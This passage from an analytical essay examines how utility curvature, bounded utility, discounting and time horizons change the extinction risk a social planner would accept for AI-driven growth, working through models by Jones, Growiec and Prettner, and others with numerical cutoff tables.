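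Mathematics also has infinite numbers of different sizes. Hájek uses John Conway's surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole but still larger than any finite number. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* instead uses ratios between utilities and allows those ratios to be infinite. With either method, a planner could prefer a 1% risk to a 99% risk. With ratios, the planner could also put a price on safety again. The prospect with a 10% extinction risk would be worth nine tenths of the prospect with none, and the planner with γ = 0.7 would again pay just under 30% of consumption to remove the risk.

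These methods break the ties but do not change the original verdict. One per cent of a surreal infinity is still greater than any finite sum, so a planner choosing between a 99% extinction risk and a finite future without AI would still take the risk.

### Accepting extreme stakes

Some philosophers think that a large enough possible benefit can justify almost any risk. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends the view that a tiny chance of enormous value can be better than a guarantee of modest value. The forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* gives an example in which a donor can either save one life for certain or pay for research that will almost surely fail. Expected value favours the research because success would create infinitely many blissful lives, or at least an enormous number.

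Wilkinson argues for taking such gambles because people who refuse them must turn down trades that look obviously attractive, and their choices can depend on events that they cannot affect. For example, if total value has a ceiling, an extra happy life adds less when the world has already contained many happy lives, so a donor would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

The Egyptian example is a weak argument against economists who use γ above 1. They cap each person's utility at each moment and then add up the utilities, so past lives contribute the same amount to every option and do not affect the comparison. Their total is bounded only because they discount the future, counting a life less if it comes later. People who reject discounting cannot bound the total this way.

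*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the trades that Wilkinson has in mind with a story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing, then offers a hundred years for a further 0.1% reduction in the chance of success, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

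Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risky choice has one of three uncomfortable features. Under reckless theories, it is always better to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under timid theories, it is sometimes permissible to reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a very small increase in risk. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend recklessness, and they find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods.

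People who maximise expected value are reckless when value has no upper limit and timid when it has one. The log planner in the reference gamble is therefore reckless about consumption, although the welfare sum is finite at any steady growth rate. This planner would accept a 99% extinction risk if consumption grew about 400-million-fold every year. The planner with γ = 0.7 is also reckless and accepts the same risk for growth of 30%, a rate that economists have seriously proposed. At γ = 2, some risks are too high for any growth rate to justify.

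Under reckless theories, infinite outcomes also affect calculations that seem to exclude them. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any guaranteed finite one. The log planner's 58% cutoff assumes that growth with AI is exactly 30%. If the planner assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to a singularity that humanity survives, and zero probability to a singularity without AI, the expected sum with AI becomes infinite and the cutoff rises to 100%.

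Extreme stakes can also favour caution. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism so that it applies to disasters as well as prizes. On this view, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some far greater disaster is worse. A planner who thinks that humanity has a vast future without AI could therefore justify refusing even a very small extinction risk. As long as the sums are finite, the planner can weigh the vast futures with and without AI against each other.

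A planner who is unsure how to value outcomes faces a related problem. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who handle uncertainty about values by taking expectations must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. Suppose the planner in the reference gamble thinks there is a 99% chance that γ is 2 and a 1% chance that it is 0.7, and weights the welfare sums by those probabilities. The weighted average with AI is then infinite, while the sum without AI is finite under both values, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. The 7.4% cutoff applies only if the planner rules out values of γ low enough to make the sum infinite.

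## Bounded utility and the small risks it accepts

When γ is above 1, flow utility cannot rise above ū, so even a singularity today would raise the welfare sum only to ū/ρ. In the reference gamble at γ = 2, this limit is 7/0.03, or 233.3 years of today's consumption. The world without AI is already worth 213.3, because people start with flow utility of 6 out of a maximum of 7, and ordinary growth gradually adds most of the remaining unit. AI can therefore add at most 20, and the planner would refuse any extinction risk above 20/233.3, or 8.6%, however fast AI made the economy grow. Growth of 30% a year already justifies a risk of up to 7.4%, so infinite growth raises the cutoff by little more than one percentage point.

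### The cutoff for a singularity

Jones derives a formula for this upper limit. With today's consumption as the unit, ū equals v + 1/(γ−1), and the two welfare sums are

W0 = ū/ρ − 1/((γ−1)(ρ + (γ−1)g0))

WA = ū/ρ

The term subtracted in W0 is the utility that people miss, over all future time, because they are not infinitely rich. Dividing this shortfall by WA gives the cutoff:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × ρ/(ρ + (γ−1)g0)

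The first fraction is the share of the maximum flow utility that people lack today. The second accounts for ordinary growth, which would close part of that gap without AI. A higher v lowers the cutoff because people have more to lose. A higher g0 also lowers it, since people then have less to gain from AI.

Jones discounts at 2% a year, the sum of 1% for time preference net of births and a 1% annual death rate. Growth without AI is also 2%, and v is 6. At γ = 2, the first fraction is 1/7 and the second is 1/2, so the cutoff is 1/14, or about 7.1%. The table gives his results for a singularity and for growth of 10% a year.

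| Curvature γ | Ceiling ū | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

A bound on utility makes the planner cautious only if people are already close to it. Utility is bounded in the first row too, yet the planner would accept a 93% chance of extinction in return for a singularity. The bound in that row is nearly 18 times today's flow utility. Getting halfway to it from today's level would take a 10³⁰-fold rise in consumption, or almost 700 years of 10% growth. At γ = 2, consumption only has to double to get halfway, which takes seven years at the same growth rate.

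### How long to run a risky AI

Jones also has a simpler model, in which the planner chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, the growth and the risk all arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings exceeds the expected loss of life:

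g > δ·v(c)

δ is the risk per year of use. The planner stops using AI when the value of a year of life reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example. The value of a year of life is 6 today, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and extra consumption benefits them less.

With log utility, the value of a year of life, v, rises very slowly with consumption, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, so it reaches 10, the level at which the planner stops, when consumption has risen by 57%. This takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

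If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below today's value of 6. The planner then never switches the AI on, even with log utility. This model can therefore be more sensitive to the size of the risk than to the curvature of utility. Jones stresses that both risk figures are made up.

Because v depends on consumption, rich and poor people with the same utility function disagree about AI. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption has a v of only 2.5. That person would run the 2% AI for about five years and would accept a 14% risk for a singularity, twice what the average American would accept. Jones notes more generally that poorer people have more reason to gamble.

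The simple model also favours AI because its economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarises and extends Jones's paper, adds 2% annual growth for those years and spreads the risk over time. For a planner with nearly logarithmic utility, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The change matters much less when AI growth is very fast and curvature is high, because consumption is already so high when the AI stops that another 2% a year adds little utility.

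### Longer lives and lower discount rates

AI might help people live longer as well as make them richer. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29% with 10% growth, and from 7.1% to 30% with a singularity. At γ = 3, both cutoffs rise to about 27%.

The ceiling on utility limits how good each year can be but not how many years people live, so longer lives can still add welfare. Halving mortality reduces the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the maximum welfare sum at γ = 2 from 350 to 467. Even with no extra growth, this would justify an extinction risk of almost 26%. Medical gains therefore account for nearly all of the risk accepted in these cases.

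*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, objects that Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. If AI can double lifespans and cause explosive economic growth, it could presumably also change how many children people have. The post replaces mortality with population growth and finds that the acceptable risk rises linearly with it, so fast enough population growth would justify almost certain extinction. Bounded utility doesn't prevent this, because the bound applies to each person's utility, and a planner who adds up utilities can still increase the total by adding people.

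Jones anticipated part of this objection. With a fixed birth rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, so he also considers a world in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans eventually doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve this. A selfish person who wants to live longer but does not care about the size of the population would also reach the original model's cutoffs, given a time preference of 1% and the same death rates.

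The total discount rate has a large effect even without medical progress. If Jones's rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. As the rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because a singularity only gives people sooner what ordinary growth would have given them eventually. At γ = 2, getting it sooner is worth at most 50 years of today's consumption, however low the rate, but the value of the future that extinction would destroy grows without limit as the rate falls toward zero.

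At a discount rate of exactly zero, the cutoff is undefined because both welfare sums are infinite, even though flow utility is bounded. A constant yearly hazard of extinction would keep the sums finite, since it has the same effect in the formula as discounting. Planners who refuse to discount at all need another way to compare futures.

Patience and longer lives together reverse the result. Suppose again that the total discount rate is 0.55% without AI, and that halving mortality lowers it to 0.05% with AI. At γ = 2, the maximum welfare sum with AI is 14,000, compared with about 1,230 without it, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 91%. The cutoff is also 91% at γ = 3. If the discount rate with AI fell to zero, the welfare sum with AI would be infinite, while the sum without AI would still be finite. The planner would then accept any risk short of certainty, as in the reference gamble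 at γ = 0.7.

This possibility is plausible in these models. Growiec and Prettner note that the discount rate might decline towards zero if medical progress greatly lengthened lives. A γ above 1 therefore prevents infinite sums caused by consumption, but not those caused by longevity or population growth.

### Choosing a utility function by its verdict

Jones sets aside values of γ of 1 or below partly because what they imply about a singularity strikes him as "unappealing". This uses the model's result to choose its inputs, which is not obviously legitimate.

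Economists who study choice under risk treat a utility function as a summary of which gambles a person would take, and this provides one defence of bounded utility. If someone maximises expected utility and assigns death a finite value, but would refuse a 99% chance of death however large the prize, then no unbounded utility function describes them. Their refusal is a good reason to use a bounded one. Koopmans tested discount rates in a similar way.

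*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* applies this method openly. Its author thinks that a planner who adds up everyone's utility takes too much risk for the sake of a larger population, and so makes the value of extra people fall as their number grows, logarithmically in one version and faster in another. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk falls from 52% to 36% in the first version and to 8% in the second. The post recommends using such models partly to reject those that seem too risky.

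The trouble is that the model can then no longer tell anybody whether the risk is too high. If a planner picks γ because it gives a small cutoff, the small cutoff is no evidence for caution. A reader who commented on the blog post let the argument run the other way. The commenter was surprised by how much risk the model accepted, found the analysis sound, and became slightly more comfortable with AI risk as a result. (The commenter's own estimate of the risk, about 60%, was still too high for the model to approve.)

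The unappealing conclusion could also come from two other assumptions in Jones's model: the planner cannot wait for safer AI, and the end of humanity is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Someone who finds a 99% extinction risk outrageous may be objecting to either assumption, and raising γ would correct neither. Raising γ would also change the model's results on unrelated questions. With 3% time preference and 2% growth, going from log utility to γ = 2 raises the interest rate in the Ramsey rule from 5% to 7%, and a planner who uses the higher rate will invest less in everything from railways to schools.

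The first answer seems right, because a planner who is certain that no prize could justify a 99% extinction risk should not use a utility function under which some prize could. But this certainty gives little guidance on how far above 1 γ should be. In Jones's model, somebody who would never accept a risk above 50% for a singularity needs a γ of at least 1.13, and somebody whose limit is 10% needs at least 1.77. The risk limit and γ express the same judgment, so evidence for a particular γ has to come from somewhere else.

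Growiec and Prettner take that route and use 1.5 as their main value because studies of how people save and work suggest a similar value. They also doubt that such studies settle what humanity as a whole would accept. A risk that kills everyone together may call for more caution than the same risk spread across separate people. But in practice, a few leaders of AI companies may take the risk on everyone's behalf, and their careers suggest that they are less afraid of risk than most people. Growiec and Prettner suggest that log utility may capture some of this pressure toward risk. Used this way, γ describes the people likely to make the decision and has no bearing on whether it would be a good one.

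### Where utility is zero

Even with γ fixed at 1.5, the planner's cutoff could be 0.28% with Growiec and Prettner's zero of utility or 16% with Jones's v of 6.

Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

which is zero at bare subsistence, where C is 1, and has a ceiling of 2 at γ = 1.5.

With C at 47,000, the starting value their results imply, today's flow utility is about 1.99 out of a possible 2. Even a singularity could make life only half a per cent better, so hardly any risk is worth taking for it. With v set to 6, today's flow utility is 6 out of a possible 8, and a singularity would make life a third better.

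If the 47,000 is really an annual income in dollars, then the calculation sets subsistence at one dollar a year. The tolerable risk then depends heavily on the choice of units, even though dividing by subsistence was supposed to make units irrelevant, as the paper points out. Measuring the same income in cents would raise C to 4.7 million and cut the tolerable risk at γ = 1.5 from 0.28% to 0.028%.

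The implied value of life is also hard to believe. With γ = 1.5, a year of life at American levels of consumption would be worth about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. With γ = 2, it would be worth nearly $1.9 billion.

The paper has since appeared in *Economic Modelling*, according to Growiec's list of publications, and Growiec and Prettner have released replication files that readers can use to check the starting value. One entry in the April 2026 version's table looks like a misprint. For γ = 1.5, ρ = 1% and 5% growth, the table lists a cutoff of 0.17%, the same as for 10% growth, but the formula gives 0.11%.

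The zero of utility also affects their other main result. At γ = 1.5, their planner accepts an AI that is certain to kill everyone only if it takes at least 196 years to do so. With v = 6, that minimum falls to 63 years.

It also changes which forecasts of AI doom would lead the planner to refuse AI. At a cutoff of 0.28%, the planner refuses AI even on the 0.38% risk estimated by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. At a cutoff of 16%, the planner accepts AI on that estimate and also on 15%, the midpoint of Elon Musk's range of 10% to 20%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid AI unless it were almost completely safe, but this conclusion depends heavily on the starting value of 47,000.

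Using v = 6 with γ = 2 or γ = 1.5 also implies that people in the least developed countries have lives worse than death, an absurd conclusion that few of them would share. At γ = 2, utility is zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. At γ = 1.5, it is zero at one sixteenth, or $2,500. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which would place people there at about $800. With log utility, the zero point is about $100 a year, and the problem disappears.

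This does not necessarily invalidate Jones's cutoffs, because his planner compares only futures that start from American consumption and rise. But it suggests that a single curve with constant γ cannot describe both what rich people pay for safety and what poor people think of their lives. The next table shows how the results change depending on which of the two a modeler matches. It keeps Growiec and Prettner's 3% time preference and their growth rates of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it. In the middle column, utility is zero at one fiftieth of today's consumption, roughly the living standard of the poorest countries.

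| Curvature γ | Cutoff if utility is zero at 1/47,000 of today's consumption | Cutoff if it is zero at 1/50 | Cutoff if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 7.8% |

The choice of zero, the consumption level at which life begins to be worth living, changes the cutoff for acceptable risk by a factor of about one and a half with log utility and almost 7,000 at γ = 2. The more sharply utility curves, the closer people already are to its ceiling for any given zero, so a small error in the zero causes a large error in the cutoff. If v is 6, raising γ from 1.5 to 2 halves the cutoff. Moving the zero to one fiftieth of today's consumption lowers the cutoff by nearly as much at γ = 1.5, and by a factor of seven at γ = 2.

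## Whether evidence can show that utility is bounded

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 partly because of Robert Hall's study of saving and Raj Chetty's study of work. Hall's results point to a γ well above 1, but Chetty's do not. A more basic problem is that both economists studied ordinary consumption levels, while a bound on utility concerns levels nobody has ever reached.

### Estimates of curvature from work, saving and risk

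Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, works out γ from how people respond to higher pay. A 1% rise in wages makes an extra hour of work pay 1% more. It also makes workers richer, which lowers the value of each extra dollar by about γ%. If γ exceeds 1, the second effect is larger for someone who lives on wages alone, so that person works less. Studies of wages and working hours find no sharp reductions of this kind, so γ cannot be very high.

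Chetty applies a fuller version of this argument, which allows for income from wealth, to 33 sets of published estimates. The average γ is 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78. People might also enjoy consumption more when they work, which would hide some of the curvature. Chetty uses evidence on how far spending falls after job loss, disability or retirement to limit the size of this effect, and accounting for it raises the average to 0.97. His central estimate of γ is 1, and his upper bound is 2.

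These results do not support a γ above 1, but they do not rule it out. If higher wages do not change hours worked and a third of income comes from wealth, Chetty's formula gives a γ of 1.5, the main value Growiec and Prettner use.

Studies of saving give higher estimates of γ. By the Ramsey rule, a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate should speed up consumption growth by 1/γ percentage points. Economists call this response the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Hall's *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988) found no strong evidence in twentieth-century American data that the elasticity was above zero. An elasticity of 0.1 would mean a γ of 10.

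Havranek's *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2015) collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity from 169 studies. Researchers had too often discarded negative or statistically insignificant results, which raised the average by about 0.5. After correction, the average from economy-wide data was zero. Havranek's best guess for the literature as a whole is about one third, equivalent to a γ of 3.

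A third group of studies measures risk aversion separately from willingness to shift consumption over time. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, gathered 1,021 such estimates and found that selective reporting had exaggerated them about sevenfold. The corrected average was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, where studies mostly look at asset prices.

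The next table puts these averages into the reference gamble.

| Evidence | Implied γ | Risk cutoff in the reference gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Work, Chetty's simpler estimate | 0.71 | any risk short of certainty |
| Work, allowing for greater enjoyment of consumption | 0.97 | 67% |
| Risk, economics studies | 1 | 58% |
| Risk, finance studies | 2 to 7 | 7.4% to 0.5% |
| Saving, Havranek's best guess | 3 | 2.9% |

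Elminejad and colleagues warn that their average estimate of 1 for relative risk aversion in economics does not justify adopting log utility. Log utility would also require an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, and the best guess is one third. CRRA utility uses a single γ for both risk and time, so it cannot match both results. In the welfare sum, γ has to cover both because the planner weighs the risk of extinction against consumption that arrives over many years.

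Expert surveys do not settle whether utility is bounded. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the discount rates governments should use for long-term decisions. More than three quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable, but most did not use the simple Ramsey rule to reach their recommendations. Even under that rule, a 2% rate is weak evidence about γ. If growth is 2%, the rate is consistent with log utility (γ = 1) and no time preference, or with a γ of 0.5 and a time preference of 1%.

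### Consumption levels that nobody has experienced

The curvature of utility can vary with the size of the change in income. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, an earlier paper by Chetty, models people with spending commitments, such as a home, that they give up only after a large loss. A moderate loss falls entirely on the rest of their budget and hurts more than its size would suggest. Chetty estimates that curvature is about ten times as high for moderate shocks as for large ones. A γ measured from modest changes in income may therefore be a poor guide to a tenfold rise, let alone a millionfold one.

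Ten years of 30% growth would multiply American consumption per person by about as much as the past 150 years did. The very rich already consume at such levels, but they are an imperfect guide to a society in which everyone does. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that part of what rich people enjoy is being richer than others, which growth for everybody cannot provide.

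Two invented utility functions show how much can depend on the unobserved range of consumption. In the first, γ is 0.7 up to ten times today's consumption and 2 beyond that, with no jump in utility or its slope at the switch. Flow utility is 6 today, 9.3 at ten times today's consumption, and never more than 11.3. The cutoff in the reference gamble is 34%. Yet almost any study of people alive today would find a γ of 0.7, which would suggest that utility has no limit.

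The cutoff also depends on where the curvature changes.

| Consumption at which γ changes from 0.7 to 2 | Years to get there at 30% growth | Ceiling on flow utility | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 8 | 11.3 | 34% |
| 100 times | 15 | 19.9 | 57% |
| 1,000 times | 23 | 37.1 | 72% |
| 1,000,000 times | 46 | 276 | 93% |
| never | – | none | any risk short of certainty |

Utility is bounded in the first four rows, and it would be hard to distinguish between them using data on today's consumption. Proof that utility is bounded would therefore rule out the last row, but the planner's cutoff could still be anywhere between 34% and 93%.

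The second function starts from γ = 2 and adds an unbounded term, 0.001·log c. At a million times today's consumption, this term adds only 0.014 to a flow utility of almost 7. It changes today's curvature from 2 to 1.999, a difference no study could detect. Under 30% growth, the cutoff moves from 7.4% to 7.5%. Under a singularity, the cutoff rises from 8.6% to 100% because the extra term becomes infinite.

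Adding 0.001·c^0.3/0.3 instead would lower today's curvature to 1.9987, a change just as hard to detect. But with this term, steady growth of 30% is enough to make the sum infinite. The extra term would take 85 years of such growth to match the rest of flow utility.

Observations cover a limited range of consumption, and economists can extend any utility curve that fits them so that it either levels off or grows without bound. Evidence can make a particular extension more or less plausible, for example by showing whether γ rises with income. It cannot rule out a small unbounded term, which is enough to make the sum infinite.

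### New products and the ceiling on utility

Trammell thinks utility has a ceiling for any fixed set of products, but new products keep raising it. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that each extra horse adds less utility and that total utility approaches an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a middle-class member of that society could be with any number of horses. If so, no amount of old goods matches modern consumption, and a single number c cannot describe living standards in both societies.

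His formula treats all products alike. With N products and equal prices, people divide their consumption evenly, so they consume c/N of each, and total utility is N times the utility from one product. Adapted to the reference gamble at γ = 2, with N = 1 today, flow utility is

u = N·(7 − N/c)

The utility function has a ceiling of 7N, where N is the number of products that differ enough from one another. Consuming more of the same products brings people closer to the ceiling, and adding new products raises it. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not count as a new product, because two ordinary loaves provide the same thing.

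If the product range N grows at a constant rate and consumption grows at least as fast, utility eventually grows at the same rate as N. The welfare sum is then finite only if ρ exceeds that rate, even though γ is 2. In the table, consumption still grows at 2% without AI and 30% with it.

| Yearly growth in products without AI | Yearly growth in products with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 7.4% |
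| 1% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 2% | 55% |
| 1% | 3% or more | any risk short of certainty |

If AI only makes more of what people would have had anyway, the planner with γ = 2 remains cautious. The cutoff rises steeply if AI also speeds up the invention of products unlike any that exist.

A growing range of products would also distort some estimates of γ. In Trammell's model, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γ(g − gN)

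where gN is the growth rate of the product range. Suppose that the interest rate is 5%, ρ is 3% and consumption grows by 2%. The usual rule gives a γ of 1. If the range grows by 1% a year, the true γ at any given date is 2. People keep saving even though they expect to be richer, because they will have new things to buy. Trammell suggests that this could help explain why people seem much more averse to risk than to uneven consumption over time.

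It does not explain the gap between 1 and 3 in the economics estimates above, because the risk studies give the lower figure in that case. Steady growth in the product range would not distort Hall's method either. It would raise consumption growth by the same amount at every interest rate, and Hall measured how consumption growth responds to changes in the interest rate.

The growth rate of consumption may itself be a poor guide to how fast utility rises. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes an economy in which food output grows by 5% a year and somebody then invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1%. People gain a new source of pleasure and lose no food. But they spend a rising share of their money on quartets, so measured growth falls towards 1%. A forecast of 30% growth therefore does not show how fast utility would rise, and a future with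 slower measured growth could be better.

Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, goes further and assumes that people can have enough of any single good. Utility from each good is

u(c) = c − βc²/2

which peaks when c reaches 1/β. Total utility can still rise forever as the number of goods grows. Suppose that people have reached the peak for every good and then cut their consumption of each by 10%. They lose only 1% of their utility, and the freed resources can supply about 11% more goods at the new level. If inventing the goods costs nothing, total utility ends up 10% higher. A social planner would therefore never leave people satiated in the long run.

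A market economy might invent too few new goods once people are satiated with the existing ones, even though new goods would benefit everybody. More of the existing goods has no value to satiated people, but prices still reflect what those goods cost to make, and inventors judge their costs and revenues by these prices. In one version of this model, the economy can settle into a "leisure society" in which people are nearly satiated and work less and less. A planner who expects markets to run the AI economy should therefore consider which of the possible new products would actually appear.

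Some evidence suggests satiation in single categories of goods. Saint-Paul cites estimates by Moneta and Chai, who found that spending on many types of goods stops rising, or even falls, at high incomes. Spending on leisure services followed this pattern in the 1968 data but not in later data, and Saint-Paul thinks a wider range of services probably explains the change. This fits Trammell's picture, although spending data do not measure how much better people's lives became.

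### Why variety may not raise welfare without limit

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell guesses that utility from today's goods has an upper limit, that future goods could raise this limit, and that new goods have already raised it many times. Even a long series of increases would not show that the limit can rise forever.

One obstacle to unbounded utility is limited time. In Trammell's formula, people can enjoy each new product without giving up any of the old ones. In practice, somebody who spends an evening at a concert cannot spend it reading. Once people have filled their day, a new product helps only if it is better than whatever it replaces. Utility could then grow without limit only if an hour could become better without limit, or if AI somehow expanded how much a person can experience in an hour.

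New products may also add less and less to the ceiling on utility, whereas Trammell's infinite case depends on each adding as much as the first. If the first product adds 1, the second a quarter, the third a ninth, and so on, even infinitely many products would raise the ceiling only to about 1.64. If the second instead adds a half, the third a third, and so on, the ceiling has no limit but rises only with the logarithm of the number of products. Steady growth in variety then has the same effect as steady growth in consumption under log utility, and the discounted sum is finite.

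In a comment on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel doubted that novelty mattered. Riedel got the same slowdown in measured growth from a good that had always been available but that people didn't want until they were rich enough. This suggests treating every possible good, including goods nobody has invented, as part of one fixed utility function. Inventions then let people reach more of that function, but whether it is bounded remains as uncertain as before.

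### The St Petersburg game

The best-known argument for bounded utility relies on logical consistency instead of data. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads and doubles with each further toss. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility as the solution because it makes the game's expected utility finite.

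The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that this solution fails if the casino offers larger prizes. If utility has no upper limit, the casino can always choose prizes whose utility doubles with each toss, which makes the expected utility infinite again. Only a bounded utility function keeps expected utility finite for every possible set of prizes.

The log planner in the reference gamble faces the same problem when growth is uncertain. Suppose that growth with AI is 4% with probability one half, 8% with probability one quarter, 16% with probability one eighth, and so on. The welfare sum is finite at each of these rates, but under log utility it rises in proportion to growth. Each possibility adds two percentage points to expected growth, so the expected sum is infinite and the cutoff is 100%. At γ = 2, the sum cannot exceed 233.3 under any odds. The log planner's cutoff therefore depends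 on how quickly the probabilities fall at growth rates that nobody has studied, although no forecaster believes these particular odds.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that expected utility theory is consistent only if utility is bounded. The theory's continuity axiom says that if a prize is better than the status quo, and the status quo is better than death, then some chance of death must make a gamble between the prize and death exactly as good as the status quo. With an infinite prize, no such chance exists, so the planner with γ = 0.7 violates the axiom.

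The argument should persuade only people who apply the axioms to every conceivable gamble. Someone who applies them only to gambles with a finite number of outcomes, each with finite utility, can keep an unbounded utility function without contradiction, but needs another way to evaluate an AI future with an infinite welfare sum. Even if Arrow's conclusion is right, it shows only that utility has a ceiling, not how high it is. The function that changes curvature at a million times today's consumption satisfies the continuity axiom and still gives a cutoff of 93%.

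A low ceiling on utility has its own drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Suppose a planner has γ = 2 and society is already a thousand times richer than today's. Flow utility is then 6.999 out of a possible 7, so the planner would refuse an additional extinction risk of 0.02% even in return for unlimited consumption. Refusing seems reasonable if the extra wealth would buy only more of the same things, but it is harder to accept if the wealth would bring experiences as far beyond that society's as modern medicine and music are beyond a life with nothing but horses.

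## Limits on the horizon and limits on growth

Even with unbounded flow utility, the welfare sum is finite if it stops at a fixed date, if it counts only people alive today, or if consumption cannot keep growing exponentially. The first two conditions are choices about what to value, while the third is a claim about the physical world that could be wrong.

### A fixed end date

If the reference gamble has an end date, the planner adds up discounted utility in both futures only up to that date. With log utility and a horizon of 20 years, the well-being people already have is worth 90.2 years of today's consumption. Growth adds 2.7 years without AI and 40.6 with it, so the cutoff for extinction risk is 1 − 92.9/130.9, or 29%.

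| Years counted | Cutoff at γ = 0.7 | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 29% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 85% | 45% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% | 7.7% |
| no end | any risk short of certainty | 58% | 7.4% |

At γ = 0.7, the chance of survival that the planner requires depends heavily on the end date. Beyond the first few decades, the sum with AI grows by about 6% for each extra year, so this cutoff roughly halves for every 12 years added to the horizon. At γ = 1 and γ = 2, summing over a century gives nearly the same cutoff as summing forever, because discounting leaves little weight on later years.

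When γ = 2, the cutoff falls slightly as the horizon lengthens. AI brings people close to the ceiling on utility within about a decade, and ordinary growth slowly catches up. Later years therefore add little to AI's advantage, but they still add to what extinction would destroy.

An end date also matters if the full sum is finite but close to diverging. The planner with γ = 0.901 accepts a 99% risk when counting every future year, but only 76% when counting a century.

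With a fixed horizon, the planner can stop discounting. A planner with log utility would then accept an extinction risk of 36% over 25 years and 67% over 100 years.

Any end date is arbitrary. The reference gamble gives no reason to choose 50 years over 100, yet at γ = 0.7 the result is an 85% risk for 50 years and a 99% risk for 100. A fixed date also distorts saving, because a planner who cares about nothing after year 50 has no reason to leave any capital for year 51. Requiring some capital to remain avoids this, but the planner then has to decide how much, which depends on how people will live after the end date.

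The usual reply is that forecasts beyond some date carry no information. Latham-Proença (2026) reasons this way in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving that estimates what poorer countries would lose if AI-driven growth reached them ten years late. The note uses log utility, does not discount well-being, and stops after 25 years, enough to cover a 15-year takeoff in rich countries plus the ten-year delay. After that, the income gap in the model stops widening. Growth might then continue, fade or accelerate, or the poorer countries might catch up. Latham-Proença stops there because the model "has much less to say about what follows".

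This is a reasonable way to choose a date, but it does not justify giving later years a value of zero. Someone who knows nothing about which path will be better after year 20 should give both paths the same value from then on. That shared value cancels out if everyone survives on both paths, but not if one path risks extinction, because extinction would destroy it.

Suppose the planner values the years after year 20 as if growth were an ordinary 2%, with or without AI. The cutoff then falls from 45% to 25% at γ = 0.7, from 29% to 15% with log utility, and from 9.4% to 4.3% at γ = 2. A planner who ignores those years because they are hard to predict therefore greatly understates the loss from extinction.

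Another way to avoid an arbitrary end date is to derive it from the planner's values. In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, Nakano and Nishimura (2025) let the planner choose how many generations should live. Each generation adds to total welfare only the amount by which its well-being exceeds a set threshold. Because all generations share the same starting capital, adding another may eventually lower the total.

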